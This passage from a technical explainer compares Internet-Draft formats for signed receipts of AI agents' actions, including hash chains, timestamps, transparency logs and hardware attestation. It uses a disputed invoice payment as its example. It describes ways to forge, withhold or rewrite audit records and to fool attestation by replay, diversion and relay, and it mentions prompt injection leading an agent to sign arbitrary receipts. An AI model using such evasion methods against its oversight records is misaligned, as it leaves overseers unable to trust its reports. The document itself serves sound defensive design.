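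A signed chain therefore protects the record from everyone except the holder of the key. If the company holds the key, the chain helps it show that no outsider, or employee without the key, has edited its records. The chain doesn't help the vendor, who suspects the company itself. To detect the new version, the vendor would need something from outside the chain, such as an earlier copy of the last hash, 85.

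### Six conditions for a valid chain

A set of receipts can be faulty even when each one has a valid signature. In version 01 of the draft, Toraman numbers the receipts from 0 and lists six conditions that a verifier must detect, any one of which makes the chain fail.

| Condition | What the verifier found |
|---|---|
| chain-link-broken | A previous hash is missing or doesn't match the receipt before, or the first receipt has one |
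| chain-sequence-duplicate | Two receipts have the same number |
| chain-sequence-gap | A number is missing, or the chain does not start at 0 |
| chain-scope-mismatch | The receipts belong to more than one chain |
| chain-tenant-split | The receipts name more than one customer of the system |
| chain-key-discontinuity | One agent appears with two different key names |

The verifier has to report each condition separately, because they call for different responses. Two different receipts numbered 7 mean the signer has produced two versions of events. Two identical receipts numbered 7 are probably an accidental copy. The chain fails in both cases, but the verifier should report when the receipts are identical.

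The last condition catches an intruder who holds another key that the bank trusts and uses it to add receipts in the invoice agent's name. Toraman acknowledges two gaps. The intruder can add receipts under a new agent's name, since the format doesn't specify which agents may write to a chain. The intruder can also avoid detection by registering a second key under the same name as the first, because the verifier compares only the names. The condition also requires honest companies to start a new chain whenever they replace an agent's key.

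Because the receipts must start at 0, the company can't show the bank only those from the day of the payment. If the agent has made 1,000 tool calls a day for a year, the company has to hand over about 365,000 receipts to prove the position of one.

The re-signed chain in the invoice example would pass all six conditions, even if the company left out the most recent receipts. To detect such an omission, Toraman provides for a separately signed statement of the chain's latest number and hash, which the verifier treats separately from the six conditions.

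### How three of the drafts differ

Toraman, Farley and Sahu all use Ed25519 signatures and SHA-256 hashes, though Farley also permits other signature algorithms. The three differ mainly in what the signature and the link cover.

| | Toraman | Farley | Sahu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | An action and its verdict | A policy decision | An attempted action and whether it succeeded |
| Chain | Required and numbered | Optional, without numbers | Required, without numbers |
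| What the link hashes | The previous receipt without its signature | The whole previous receipt in canonical form | The previous receipt exactly as sent |
| Unknown extra fields | The verifier rejects the receipt | The signature covers them if they are in the payload | The verifier ignores them, and the signature does not cover them |

Sahu's link is the simplest to check. The verifier hashes the previous line of the file exactly as stored, so two programs can compute the same link even if they produce different canonical forms. The link also covers extra fields that the signature leaves out. If somebody changes such a field in the fifth receipt, its signature still passes but the link from the sixth fails. Extra fields in the last receipt aren't protected this way, because no later receipt links to it. The company also has to store every line unchanged. If its database rearranges the fields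 when it saves a receipt, the links will fail.

Farley includes the signature in the link so that re-signing an old receipt with a new key leaves a trace. Toraman excludes the signature but includes the key's name, so re-signing leaves a trace if the new key has a different name.

Toraman's draft also describes how to wrap a receipt for registration in a transparency log under the IETF's SCITT architecture (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The reference software can't do this yet because it leaves out two entries that such a log requires. Sahu's scheme requires no outside service, so that organisations can use it on systems cut off from the internet.

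None of the three has had much independent testing. Of the eleven implementations Farley lists, the eight whose main purpose is to create or verify receipts come from Farley's own organisations. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads the receipts, a policy engine and a transparency log. Sahu counts four independent verifiers, but one is a set of extra modes in a tool that already belongs to another of the four. Toraman reports verifiers in five programming languages but acknowledges that only one is an independent check on the others.

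### Who should hold the signing key

Whoever holds the key can rewrite the chain, so a receipt's value depends on who holds it. A receipt for the invoice payment could come from the agent's runtime (the software that runs the agent), a gateway that the operator places between the agent and its tools, a mediator run by another organisation, or the bank.

| Signer | Who can forge or alter a receipt | Who can withhold one |
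|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime | The operator, or an attacker who has taken over the runtime | The same parties |
| Operator's gateway | The operator, or an attacker who has taken over the gateway | The same parties, and the agent if it can reach the bank another way |
| Separate mediator | The mediator | The mediator, and the operator if it can send orders around the mediator |
| Bank | The bank | The bank |

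Signing in the runtime is the easiest method to install and the weakest. If a prompt injection makes the agent run commands, and the signing key is in a file the agent can read, the attacker can sign any receipt. In his survey of receipt systems, Figuera places the Agent Passport System in this group because the agent that carries out an action also signs the receipt.

A gateway keeps the signing key away from the agent. Farley's reference software does this for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It runs as a separate program that checks each tool call against the policy and signs the decision. This is useful if the company distrusts its agent, but the company still controls the gateway and its key. The gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that has a copy of the bank password can pay without leaving a receipt.

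A mediator run by another organisation would protect the vendor from a dishonest company, provided that the organisation and the company don't collude. The company could still bypass the mediator unless the bank refuses orders that arrive any other way. Real examples are hard to find. Figuera reports that Pipelock, a security gateway for agents, signs receipts in a process that is separate from the agent but run by the operator. Signing by an independent third party is only planned.

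Toraman points out that two keys show only that two keys exist, not that separate organisations hold them, and that a signer's claim to be independent proves nothing. The bank has to find out for itself who controls the mediator.

If the bank signs the receipt, neither the company nor the vendor can forge it, and they can avoid it only by not using the bank. But the bank has only the payment order and its own reply. A gateway or mediator has the tool calls, and the runtime also has the invoice, the system prompt and the model's output. The bank's receipt therefore can't show whether the company had loosened the payment policy.

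Both sides of a call can also sign. In Signet, another system in Figuera's survey, the agent's side signs, and the tool server signs a receipt for its response with its own key. Figuera suggests comparing the agent's own log with receipts from the services it called. If the log lists a payment with no matching receipt from the bank, either the log is wrong or the bank failed to issue a receipt.

### Sello, in which the receiving service signs

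Figuera's own design, Sello, gives the signing key to the service that receives the call. The agent's owner can then check what the agent did without trusting the agent or its operator. If the vendor runs the invoice agent on its own servers for the company, for example, the company is the owner and the vendor is the operator.

1. The company creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays with the company, and the public key goes into the authorisation token that the agent will show to the bank. The issuer of the token signs it.
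2. The agent sends the bank the payment order together with the token.
3. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the token and then carries out or refuses the order.
4. The bank writes a receipt with an agent identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the order and the reply, the result, and the time.
5. The bank encrypts the receipt with the company's public key from the token and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
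6. The bank sends the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that the receipt is included.
7. When the company wants to review the agent's actions, it hashes the token and searches the log for receipts labelled with that hash. It checks each receipt's proof of inclusion and the bank's signature, and then decrypts the contents.

The bank learns from the token whose key to use. If the agent supplied the key, an attacker who controlled the agent could supply a different one, and the company could not read the receipts. The issuer has signed the token, so replacing the key inside it makes the token invalid.

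The encryption makes it possible to use a public log without publishing the company's payments. But anyone can still see that this bank signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token, and so can count the agent's transactions with the bank. Anyone who obtains the token can find all of its receipts in the log but can't read them. If the company loses its private key, it can never read its past receipts again.

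In the original invoice case, the company both owned and ran the agent. With Sello, the company could not forge the bank's receipt, but it could refuse to decrypt the receipt for the insurer. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt for a regulator, so the regulator could read it without the owner's help. Nobody has built this extension yet.

The cryptography costs little. Figuera measured it on an Apple M2 laptop, using a simulated log on the same machine.

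| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a signed and encrypted receipt | 467 bytes |
| Median time to create a receipt | 0.45 ms |
| Median time to verify and decrypt one | 0.28 ms |
| Time to verify 100,000 receipts in a batch | About 32 seconds |

A service handling 1,000 calls per second would need a little under half of one processor core to create the receipts. The measurements exclude the time to send a receipt to a real log over the internet, but the service can reply to the agent before sending the receipt.

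Sello assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, but an honest service makes only its own receipts reliable. If the agent uses a bank, an e-mail provider and a calendar, and only the calendar is honest, the company can rely on the receipts for its appointments but not on those for its payments. One service can expose another's false receipt only if both took part in the same action. For a bank transfer, the receiving bank could also issue a receipt, and a missing one would be suspicious. Figuera treats this as an additional safeguard, not a guarantee.

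A dishonest bank could also sign the same payment twice to make it look like two. To prevent this, the company counts receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action, input and output and are from the same second. This can merge two real payments if the agent sends identical orders in the same second and the bank gives identical replies. A unique transaction number in each reply avoids the problem.

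The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says there is no legal duty, commercial pressure or customer demand to change this. The bank would have to manage another signing key and send data to a log, mainly for the benefit of the agent's owner. It would also give customers signed evidence they could use against it in a dispute.

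Figuera proposes three ways to create an incentive, none of which has been adopted yet. Regulators could require signed receipts, payment networks could settle only transactions that have one, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. Payment networks seem the most promising for the invoice case, because banks already have to follow their rules to take part. They would be less help with an agent that edits files or sends e-mail.

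### Storing hashes instead of contents

The company may have to give its receipts to auditors, insurers and banks, which may keep them for years. If the receipts contained full payment orders and invoices, each recipient would have a record of the company's dealings with its suppliers. The formats therefore mostly store hashes. Toraman and Farley forbid signers from including prompts or the contents of tool calls. A verifier can't fully enforce this, because a receipt would still be valid if a program mistakenly wrote a password into a free-text field such as the agent's name.

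Hashing hides a long document well, but not a value that someone can guess. Suppose a receipt contains the hash of an amount under 5,000 euros. There are only about 500,000 such amounts in whole cents, so a competitor can hash them all and see which one matches. If the hash also covers the supplier's account, and the competitor has a list of 300 likely suppliers, there are 150 million combinations. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes per second would try them all in 15 seconds.

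Toraman recommends a keyed hash for such values. The company mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses. But an investigator can't check the hash without the key either, and if the company destroys the key, nobody can match the hash to a payment order.

Farley offers a more flexible method. The software adds a different random number, called a salt, to each field before hashing it, which makes it impractical to guess the field from its hash. It then hashes the results together in pairs until a single hash remains, and signs a receipt that contains this hash. If a receipt has four fields, the company can disclose the amount by revealing it with its salt and two hashes computed from the other fields. The insurer can recalculate the final hash and confirm the amount without learning the supplier's account number. The company still decides which fields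 to reveal, and must keep the salts.

Hashes also make it harder to compare receipts from different signers. Toraman does not specify exactly what the input hash should cover, so the company might hash the amount, account and reference, while the bank hashes the complete message it received. The two hashes would differ even though both are for the same payment of 4,200 euros. Farley defines an optional shared hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it requires and the time. Two systems get the same value only if they use exactly the same time. The hash does not include the amount or the payee, so matching values do not show that both systems recorded the same payment.

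The main drawback for an investigator is that a hash can only confirm a document if somebody still has an exact copy. An invoice that a mail program has converted or saved again will not match. Suppose the company's mail system deleted the forged invoice before the real supplier complained. The receipt for reading it would still show that the agent's software recorded receiving some document shortly before the payment. But the investigator could not use the hash to recover the line claiming that the accounts staff had confirmed the new account, which is the best explanation of why the agent paid.

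## Proving when an action happened and that no record is missing

The receipt for the 4,200-euro payment gives its time as 10:42:07 on 12 March 2026. The company's software took that time from its own clock, and it could have entered any other time and still produced a valid signature. A hash chain fixes the order of the receipts but not their times. In Toraman's format, a chain can pass every check even if the payment receipt has an earlier time than the invoice receipt.

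The time matters because the real supplier complained on 2 April, three weeks after the payment. If the company wrote the receipt on 3 April, it already knew which version of events would help it. To rule this out, the vendor needs evidence from a clock that the company doesn't control.

### Setting a latest and an earliest time

The usual method is a timestamp under RFC 3161, the protocol that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) defined in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The company sends the hash of its signed receipt to a timestamp authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result, and returns it as a token. The token proves that the receipt existed by the stated time, but not that the receipt is true, because the authority receives only the hash.

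If the receipt contains a nonce from the bank, the company must have made it after the bank sent that number. This is weak evidence on its own, because the company could keep the number and write the receipt in April. A request to a timestamp authority can also include a nonce, but that nonce only lets the company confirm that the authority's answer is new.

Together, a nonce and a timestamp give an interval. For the invoice payment, it could work like this:

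1. At 10:41:50 the bank sends a nonce, which the company's software has to include in the payment order.
2. The bank carries out the order and replies with a random transaction number.
3. The software writes a receipt with the hashes of the order and the reply, and signs it.
4. The software obtains a token for the signed receipt. The token gives the time as 10:42:31, with an accuracy of one second.

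The order contains the nonce, so nobody can have written it before 10:41:50. The company couldn't calculate the hash of the reply until the bank had answered, and the receipt with that hash existed by 10:42:32. The payment therefore happened within those 42 seconds. The receipt's own time of 10:42:07 fits, while a claimed time of 10:30 would not. To check this, the vendor needs copies of the order and the reply, and has to trust the bank's record of when it sent the nonce.

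| Source of time | What it proves | Whose clock it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt's own time field | Only what the signer claims | The signer's |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The receipt existed by this time | The timestamp authority's |
| Nonce in the receipt | The signer made the receipt after this time | That of whoever sent the nonce |
| Nonce and timestamp together | The signer made the receipt within this interval | Both of the above |
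| Registration time in a log | The log had the receipt by this time | The log operator's |

The company doesn't need a token for every receipt. In a hash chain, the latest hash depends on all earlier receipts, so an hourly token covers every receipt up to that point. But the interval becomes longer. If the next token came at 11:00:00, the vendor would know only that the payment happened in the 18 minutes after the bank sent the nonce.

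Tokens also don't reliably show which of two events came first when the events are close together. Adams and colleagues explain that the tokens' times must differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. If each token is accurate to within one second, two events with tokens 1.5 seconds apart could have happened in either order.

### How a log proves that an entry is there

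Even with timestamps, the company could prepare two receipts on 12 March, one with the loosened payment policy and one with the approved policy. It could get a token for each and later show the vendor whichever suits it. RFC 3161 doesn't require the authority to publish its tokens, so the vendor might never learn of the other receipt. A public transparency log makes this riskier for the company, because other people can read the entries.

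Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, as Farley's format does with the fields of a receipt, until a single hash, called the root, remains. The log operator signs the root. The toy rule from the receipt chain (7 times the first hash plus the second, keeping the last two digits) works here too. Suppose the log has four entries with the hashes 12, 68, 85 and 31, and the second is the payment receipt.

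- The first pair gives 52, because 7 × 12 + 68 = 152.
- The second pair gives 26, because 7 × 85 + 31 = 626.
- The root is 90, because 7 × 52 + 26 = 390.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the payment receipt, it consists of the hashes 12 and 26. The vendor hashes the receipt to get 68, combines it with 12 to get 52, and combines that with 26 to get 90, which matches the signed root. If the company has altered the receipt and signed it again, the receipt's hash is now 38, the same steps give 80, and the proof fails.

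A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose the old root is 90, and four more entries arrive whose half of the tree has the hash 47. The new root is 77, the last two digits of 7 × 90 + 47 = 677. Someone who kept the old root needs only the 47 to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

Inclusion proofs stay short because each doubling of the log adds only one hash. In a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. With a chain in Toraman's format, by contrast, the verifier needs every receipt from the first one on. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines compact encodings for inclusion and consistency proofs.

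### Registering a receipt under SCITT

The IETF published its general architecture for such logs in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the receipt formats, it is on the IETF's standards track and has the community's consensus. It was written for statements about software, such as lists of components, but it allows other kinds of content. Registration has five steps:

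1. The company's software identifies itself to the transparency service that runs the log.
2. The service checks the signature on the statement, which here contains the action receipt, and confirms that the required fields are present.
3. The service applies its registration policy, which could limit who may register what.
4. The service adds the statement to the log and records the time.
5. The service returns a signed proof of inclusion, either at once or later.

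The standard also calls this last item a receipt, so this section calls it a "log proof" to avoid confusion. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check a log proof offline. The company can register a hash instead of the contents, and can use several services at once. Each service must also register its own policies so that an auditor can repeat the checks later.

Registration proves that the log held the statement at the recorded time, but the statement can still be false. Entries can also appear in a different order from the one in which the company signed them, because the company may collect receipts and submit them later. If it registers the payment receipt on 3 April, the registration time shows the delay.

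Toraman adds two checks for action receipts. The service must verify the receipt's own signature as well as the one on its wrapping, and must refuse the receipt if it can't find the key. It must also check that the entry names the right chain, because otherwise the company could file a receipt from one chain under another. These rules are largely untried, and Toraman acknowledges that nobody has published a reproducible demonstration with an outside service. *SCRAPI* (Birkholz, 2026) defines a web interface for SCITT registration, but it is still a working-group draft.

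### Four ways to hide an action

The company could delete a record from the middle of its chain, cut off the most recent records, show different histories to different people, or make no record at all. The protections differ in which of these they reveal.

| What happens | Does a hash chain reveal it? | Does a signed checkpoint? | Does a monitored log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted middle record | Yes, unless the key holder re-signs the rest | Yes, if someone outside kept one from before the deletion | Yes, if the company had registered the record |
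| Cut-off tail | No | Yes, if it covers the missing records and reaches the verifier | Yes, if the company had registered them |
| Two histories | No | Only if someone compares one history with a checkpoint from the other | Yes, if the company registered both or people reject unregistered records |
| Action never recorded | No | No | No |

*The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft still in progress and without IETF endorsement, lets each receipt carry a signed running count. The count reveals a receipt missing from the middle of the sequence, but not receipts missing from the end. Suppose the agent has issued twelve receipts, numbered 0 to 11. If the company withholds number 7, the last receipt still gives a count of 12, so the vendor knows that one is missing and which one. If the company withholds numbers 10 and 11 instead, the last remaining receipt gives a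 count of 10, which matches the ten receipts the vendor holds, so the vendor sees no sign that any are missing.

Sirkkavaara therefore lets the signer close a series with a sealing record that gives the total number of receipts. The record can also include the most serious class of action in the series, which limits what a missing receipt could have authorised if the signer was honest. But the company can withhold the sealing record along with the last receipts. Sirkkavaara calls this gap "irreducible from the held set alone" and proposes to close it by timestamping the running count.

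That works only if someone besides the company has the token, because the authority returns the token to the company, which can hide it too. The vendor could address this by requiring a token every midnight and treating a missing one as a warning.

Toraman's checkpoint is a signed statement of the number and hash of the latest receipt in a chain, and it works while the chain is still growing. If a checkpoint gives the latest number as 999 and the company presents only receipts 0 to 899, the two conflict. The verifier must report the conflict without naming a cause, since it could come from a deletion, a second history or a mistake by the signer. If the chain continues past the checkpoint's number and has the stated hash at that number, there is no conflict, because the company has added receipts since the checkpoint.

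A verifier must also ignore any checkpoint it can't authenticate. Otherwise anyone could make an honest company look guilty by presenting a forged one. Checkpoints have no expiry date, so the company can keep presenting an old one, and the bank has to set its own limit on their age. With a new checkpoint every midnight and 1,000 receipts a day, the company could still cut off almost 1,000 of the latest receipts without contradicting a checkpoint.

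Showing different people conflicting histories is called equivocation. The company could sign one chain for the bank and another for the vendor, and each would pass every check on its own. If it registers both in one log, anyone who reads the entries will find two different receipts with the same number. If it registers only one, the bank and vendor can protect themselves by rejecting receipts that come with no proof that they are in the log, as Birkholz and colleagues advise.

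The log operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the bank and the other to the vendor. Each would receive valid inclusion proofs, but for different roots, so they would have to compare their signed roots to discover this. The roots must be identical if they cover the same number of entries; otherwise, the operator must supply a consistency proof showing that the larger log extends the smaller one. Because the operator signed both roots, a pair that fails this test is evidence against it.

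Somebody has to make that comparison, and Toraman leaves this monitoring to the log's own community. Toraman warns that a person who gets a log proof from the company and never contacts the log can't detect a second version of the log. In Sello, independent witnesses also sign the root, so the operator can't rewrite it without their help.

Even an honest root doesn't guarantee that a search returns every matching receipt. Figuera describes a log that returns ten receipts for a token when it holds twenty. All ten proofs are valid, and the owner has no sign that the others exist. This can happen without bad intent, because some logs can't search by the field that Sello uses. He suggests three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete for a given log size, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent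 logs. Sello's current version doesn't guarantee complete results.

**Actions never recorded.** If no software writes a receipt for an action, there is nothing to link, count or register, and Zhao's argument about two identical logs applies. Figuera suggests certain services could issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a missing one would be suspicious, but he has not worked out the details.

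A stronger remedy is to make the record a condition of the action. This is the plan for public logs of website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling). Browsers and other clients would eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. The bank could similarly refuse any payment order that arrives without a log proof for the decision to pay. This would cover payments through that bank, but not an agent that copies customer files to a server that doesn't require proof.

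The company's accountants can also check the bank statement for payments that have no receipt, but this too works only for actions that someone else records.

### Checking a receipt years later

Suppose the dispute reaches a court in 2031. The company's signing certificate expired at the end of 2026, so a simple check would reject the receipt. Adams and colleagues describe how a timestamp token solves this. The signature still counts as valid if the court's expert confirms that the token covers it, that the token's time falls within the certificate's period of validity, and that nobody had revoked the certificate by then. The company has to get the token soon after signing, because a token issued in 2027 would be too late.

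Stolen keys are harder to deal with because a thief can backdate receipts. Suppose a thief copies the company's key on 1 May and the company revokes it on 20 June. The thief can sign a false receipt dated 12 March, and the signature will be valid, but the thief can't obtain a token or a log entry from March. Sello's verifier therefore ignores the signer's date and rejects any receipt that the log added at or after the time of revocation. Figuera presents this comparison as new for transparency logs, but Adams and colleagues described it in 2001, using a timestamp authority's clock.

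The rule doesn't catch false receipts that the thief registers between 1 May and 20 June. If the company moves the revocation date back to 1 May, the verifier will reject those receipts, but it will also reject every genuine receipt from the same seven weeks.

A dishonest company could also disown a receipt it regrets by falsely claiming that its signing key was stolen. A timestamp token from 12 March shows that the receipt was signed before a theft alleged in May, but it doesn't help if the company dates the theft to February. Adams and colleagues note that a policy can limit how long a signer has to report a stolen key. Until that period ends, nobody can be sure that a signature will remain valid.

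The timestamp authority's own key can be stolen too. The thief can then produce tokens with any date, so nobody can trust any token signed with that key. The authority may be able to pick out the genuine ones if it kept a record of every token it issued. The company can protect itself in advance by getting a second token from another authority. When an authority retires a key in an ordinary change of keys, old tokens remain valid only if the revocation notice gives the reason. Without a reason, verifiers have to reject them all.

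The algorithms used in a token can also become unsafe over time. RFC 3161 gives SHA-1 and MD5 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since constructed pairs of different files that have the same hash under each function. To keep a receipt usable, the company has to get a new token with a stronger algorithm before the old algorithm becomes unsafe. The new token should cover the receipt and its signature as well as the old token. If it covers only the old token, someone who later learns how to build another receipt with the same old hash could substitute it for the original.

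Signatures may also need replacing, because a large quantum computer could break the Ed25519 signatures that several receipt formats use. Sirkkavaara's format allows ML-DSA-65, a newer algorithm designed to resist such computers.

The expert also needs documents that may no longer be online in 2031. These include the certificates and revocation lists from 2026, the payment policy whose hash is in the receipt, and the exact version of the receipt format. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most, and later versions can change the rules.

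If the company also kept a hardware quote from that day, the expert needs the chip maker's certificates and the reference values the vendor had approved at the time. If the vendor publishes only its current values, the expert has nothing to compare an old measurement with. The company should therefore archive all these files in March 2026 and timestamp them too. Without the timestamp, the court has only the company's word that the list of approved values is the original.

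### Timestamps and log retention under EU law

In the European Union, a qualified timestamp, which comes from a provider that a national authority supervises, can shift the burden of proof. Under Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, courts presume that the timestamp shows the correct date and time and that nobody has changed the data since. If the company presents one, the vendor would have to prove the time wrong. The presumption covers whether the receipt existed at that time, but not whether its contents are true.

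A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it isn't qualified, but the company would have to show that the timestamp is reliable. Sirkkavaara points out that anyone can produce ordinary RFC 3161 tokens with free software. If the company ran its own timestamp authority, the tokens would do little to persuade the vendor, because the company would control both the clock and the key.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

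Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of the listed uses, so these duties would probably not apply to the invoice agent. Where they do apply, the Act doesn't require signatures, hash chains or outside timestamps, and a company could comply with a log it can rewrite. Six months is also short for a legal dispute. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might still be able to read how a system was designed long after its operator lawfully deleted the record of what it did.

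## Joining a receipt to attested hardware

Suppose that on 12 March the company archived a hardware quote from 09:00 and the signed receipt for the 4,200-euro payment at 10:42. The measurements in the quote match the vendor-approved version of the agent. Both the quote and the receipt pass every check, but neither shows that the software measured in the quote wrote the receipt. A different program with a copy of the signing key could have written it, on the same server or another one.

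For this reason Kamimura, whose individual Internet-Draft has no IETF endorsement, claims no combined security property for the two kinds of evidence. The draft lists several ways to exploit the missing link. In the invoice case, three of them could look like this:

- **Replay.** The company presents its March receipts with a valid quote from February, before somebody loosened the payment policy.
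- **Diversion.** The company has two servers, one approved and one altered. The altered server makes the payment, and the company shows the vendor the approved server's quote and receipts.
- **Relay.** The altered server makes the payment and writes the receipt. When the bank sends it a challenge, it forwards the challenge to the approved server and returns that server's quote.

According to Kamimura, a real link would need a protocol that ties a particular record to a particular attestation, protection against replay and substitution, a clear statement of what the link proves, and a security analysis of the whole system. The two main ways to build the link are to obtain a quote for every receipt or to use one quote to attest the key that signs the receipts.

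### Putting the receipt's hash in the quote

A quote's data field, which normally carries the nonce, can also cover the receipt. Jin and colleagues used the same technique to tie a quote to a question and its answer. Here the field contains

d = H(receipt || nonce)

The bank sends a nonce, and the company's software writes the receipt, calculates d and requests a quote containing d. The bank then recalculates d from the receipt and the nonce. If the result matches the value in the quote and the quote passes the usual checks, the approved configuration was running when the hardware signed a quote for this exact receipt. Sokolov does not present the technique as new, since Intel's SGX already has a field for this purpose.

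Under the toy hash rule, the payment receipt's hash of 68 and a nonce of 40 give a d of 16, because 7 × 68 + 40 = 516. An employee with the signing key replaced that receipt with one whose hash was 38, and every check on the chain still passed. But the new receipt gives a d of 6, because 7 × 38 + 40 = 306, so it doesn't match the existing quote. The employee now needs a new quote as well.

On a server with a TPM, that may not be hard. The chip signs whatever data a sufficiently privileged program submits, so an administrator could request a quote for the altered receipt. The registers would still match if the server doesn't measure the administrator's program. With a TEE that protects a single program, only that program can request a report, and someone can read its code to confirm that it submits only receipts it wrote. In either case, the bank should receive the quote immediately, because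 the company could otherwise keep the nonce and request a quote in April.

Sokolov (2026) states in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* that even a hardware TPM proves only that the supplied hash contributed to the quoted state. Knowing whether the action happened requires trusting the software that recorded it. This text is also an individual Internet-Draft, still in progress and not endorsed by the IETF.

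The same draft describes a link in both directions. A receipt can't contain the hash of a quote that already contains the receipt's hash, since each would have to exist before the other. The software can avoid this by first hashing only the action's outcome and putting that hash in the quote. It then signs a record that contains the outcome's hash and a hash of the quote. The quote needs to contain the outcome's hash because otherwise anyone with the signing key could write a different outcome next to a reference to the same quote.

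The time of the quote also matters, because software can't remove an entry from a TPM's boot registers without a restart. A matching quote made at 10:43 therefore covers everything the server measured from its start until then. TPM quotes also include a count of restarts. If quotes from before and after the payment both match and have the same count, the server didn't restart between them, and nothing it measured in that time was unapproved. A TEE's launch measurement can't show this, because it stays the same whatever happens after launch.

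An invoice agent has time to request a quote for each receipt. Jin and colleagues needed 98 milliseconds to produce an attestation, so attesting 1,000 tool calls a day would take less than two minutes in total. A service with 1,000 calls per second could not do this, but it could request one quote per minute for the latest hash in the chain, which also covers all the earlier receipts.

### Keeping the signing key inside the enclave

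With the second method, the software in the TEE creates a key pair when it starts and keeps the private key in protected memory. It requests one quote whose data field contains H(public key || nonce). The bank checks this quote once and then accepts receipts signed with that key. The project *co browser attestable mcp server* uses a similar method for connections. Its server puts an SGX quote into its connection certificate, along with the hash of a short-lived public key that the TEE generated, so a client can check that it is connected to the measured program.

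The quote shows that the measured software supplied this public key, but not where the private key came from or whether a copy exists elsewhere. To learn that, the bank has to check that the code generates the key itself and has no function for exporting it.

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes an open-source gateway that checks an agent's tool calls inside a TEE and signs the records with a key that never leaves the TEE. AgenTrust argues that anyone who holds an ordinary software key can construct a valid audit chain afterwards, like the employee who re-signed the payment receipt.

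| | Quote for each receipt | Attested signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware work | One quote per receipt or batch | One quote per key |
| Added time per receipt | 23 to 98 milliseconds in the tests by Duddu, Jin and their colleagues | Usually well under a millisecond |
| Freshness | The machine's state when it signed this quote | The machine's state when it attested the key |
| What a stolen receipt key permits | Nothing without a matching quote from the machine | Any receipt, until verifiers stop accepting the key |
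| What a stolen quote key permits | Any receipt with a false quote | Any receipt with a false key |

By default, the gateway treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours. Suppose a flaw in the gateway's software lets an attacker steal the signing key half an hour after an attestation. The attacker could sign false receipts on any computer for the next 23 and a half hours, and a verifier with the same limit would accept them. A shorter limit reduces the damage but requires more frequent attestations.

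An operator can combine the two methods. The enclave's key signs every receipt immediately, and once an hour the hardware signs a quote containing the latest hash in the chain. A thief with only the key can still forge receipts, but those receipts won't be in the chain that the next quote covers.

### Sokolov's four cases

Sokolov also tried the first method in the experiment with an emulated TPM and a made-up model digest. The software combined a fresh nonce with the hash of the outcome from an invented action record, and put the result in the quote's data field.

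| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | Put a different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| C | Sent the quote from case A in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | Presented a different outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected |

Only the fourth case tests the link. The old quote was still correctly signed, but its data field no longer matched the outcome. In case C, the field didn't match because the nonce differed. If a verifier sees only a single hash of the outcome and the nonce, it can't distinguish an old quote from an altered outcome, which call for different responses. In SEV-SNP and TDX, this field holds 64 bytes, enough for a 32-byte hash and a separate 32-byte nonce.

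The experiment shows only that the method is feasible on emulated hardware. Sokolov says the next step is a test with a real TPM or TEE, a full verifier and a measured model.

Sokolov pairs the verdict on the machine with a separate one on the action, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The experiment covered three of the nine possible combinations, all with an authorised action. Sokolov is most interested in the pair "authorised" and "contested", where the record looks proper but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed. The forged invoice would probably produce "authorised" and "attested", the best result of the nine, because the company had given standing permission for small invoices and nobody had altered the software.

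### A verifier that ignored the nonce

The Internet-Draft reports a second test with Veraison, an open-source verifier, again on an emulated TPM. This time Sokolov recorded the outcome's hash in a register instead of the data field. Veraison accepted the approved state. It gave its worst rating when the register held the hash of a different outcome and when Sokolov changed one byte of the signed data.

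Sokolov supplied the expected value in advance, which would be awkward with a real agent. Every payment has a different outcome and leaves a different value in the register, so the register can have no fixed reference value.

Veraison's unmodified scheme for TPM quotes checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one for the session, so an old, correctly signed quote could have passed. This follows from how the scheme works; Sokolov did not test it by submitting an old quote. The fix is for the scheme to extract the data field that holds the nonce and for the verifier's policy to compare it with the expected value. If the verifier can't do this, the application that uses it has to compare the values and refuse the quote if they differ.

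The same omission would make the first method ineffective, since the receipt's hash is also in that field. A bank relying on such a verifier could receive a good verdict on the machine alongside any receipt the company chose to attach.

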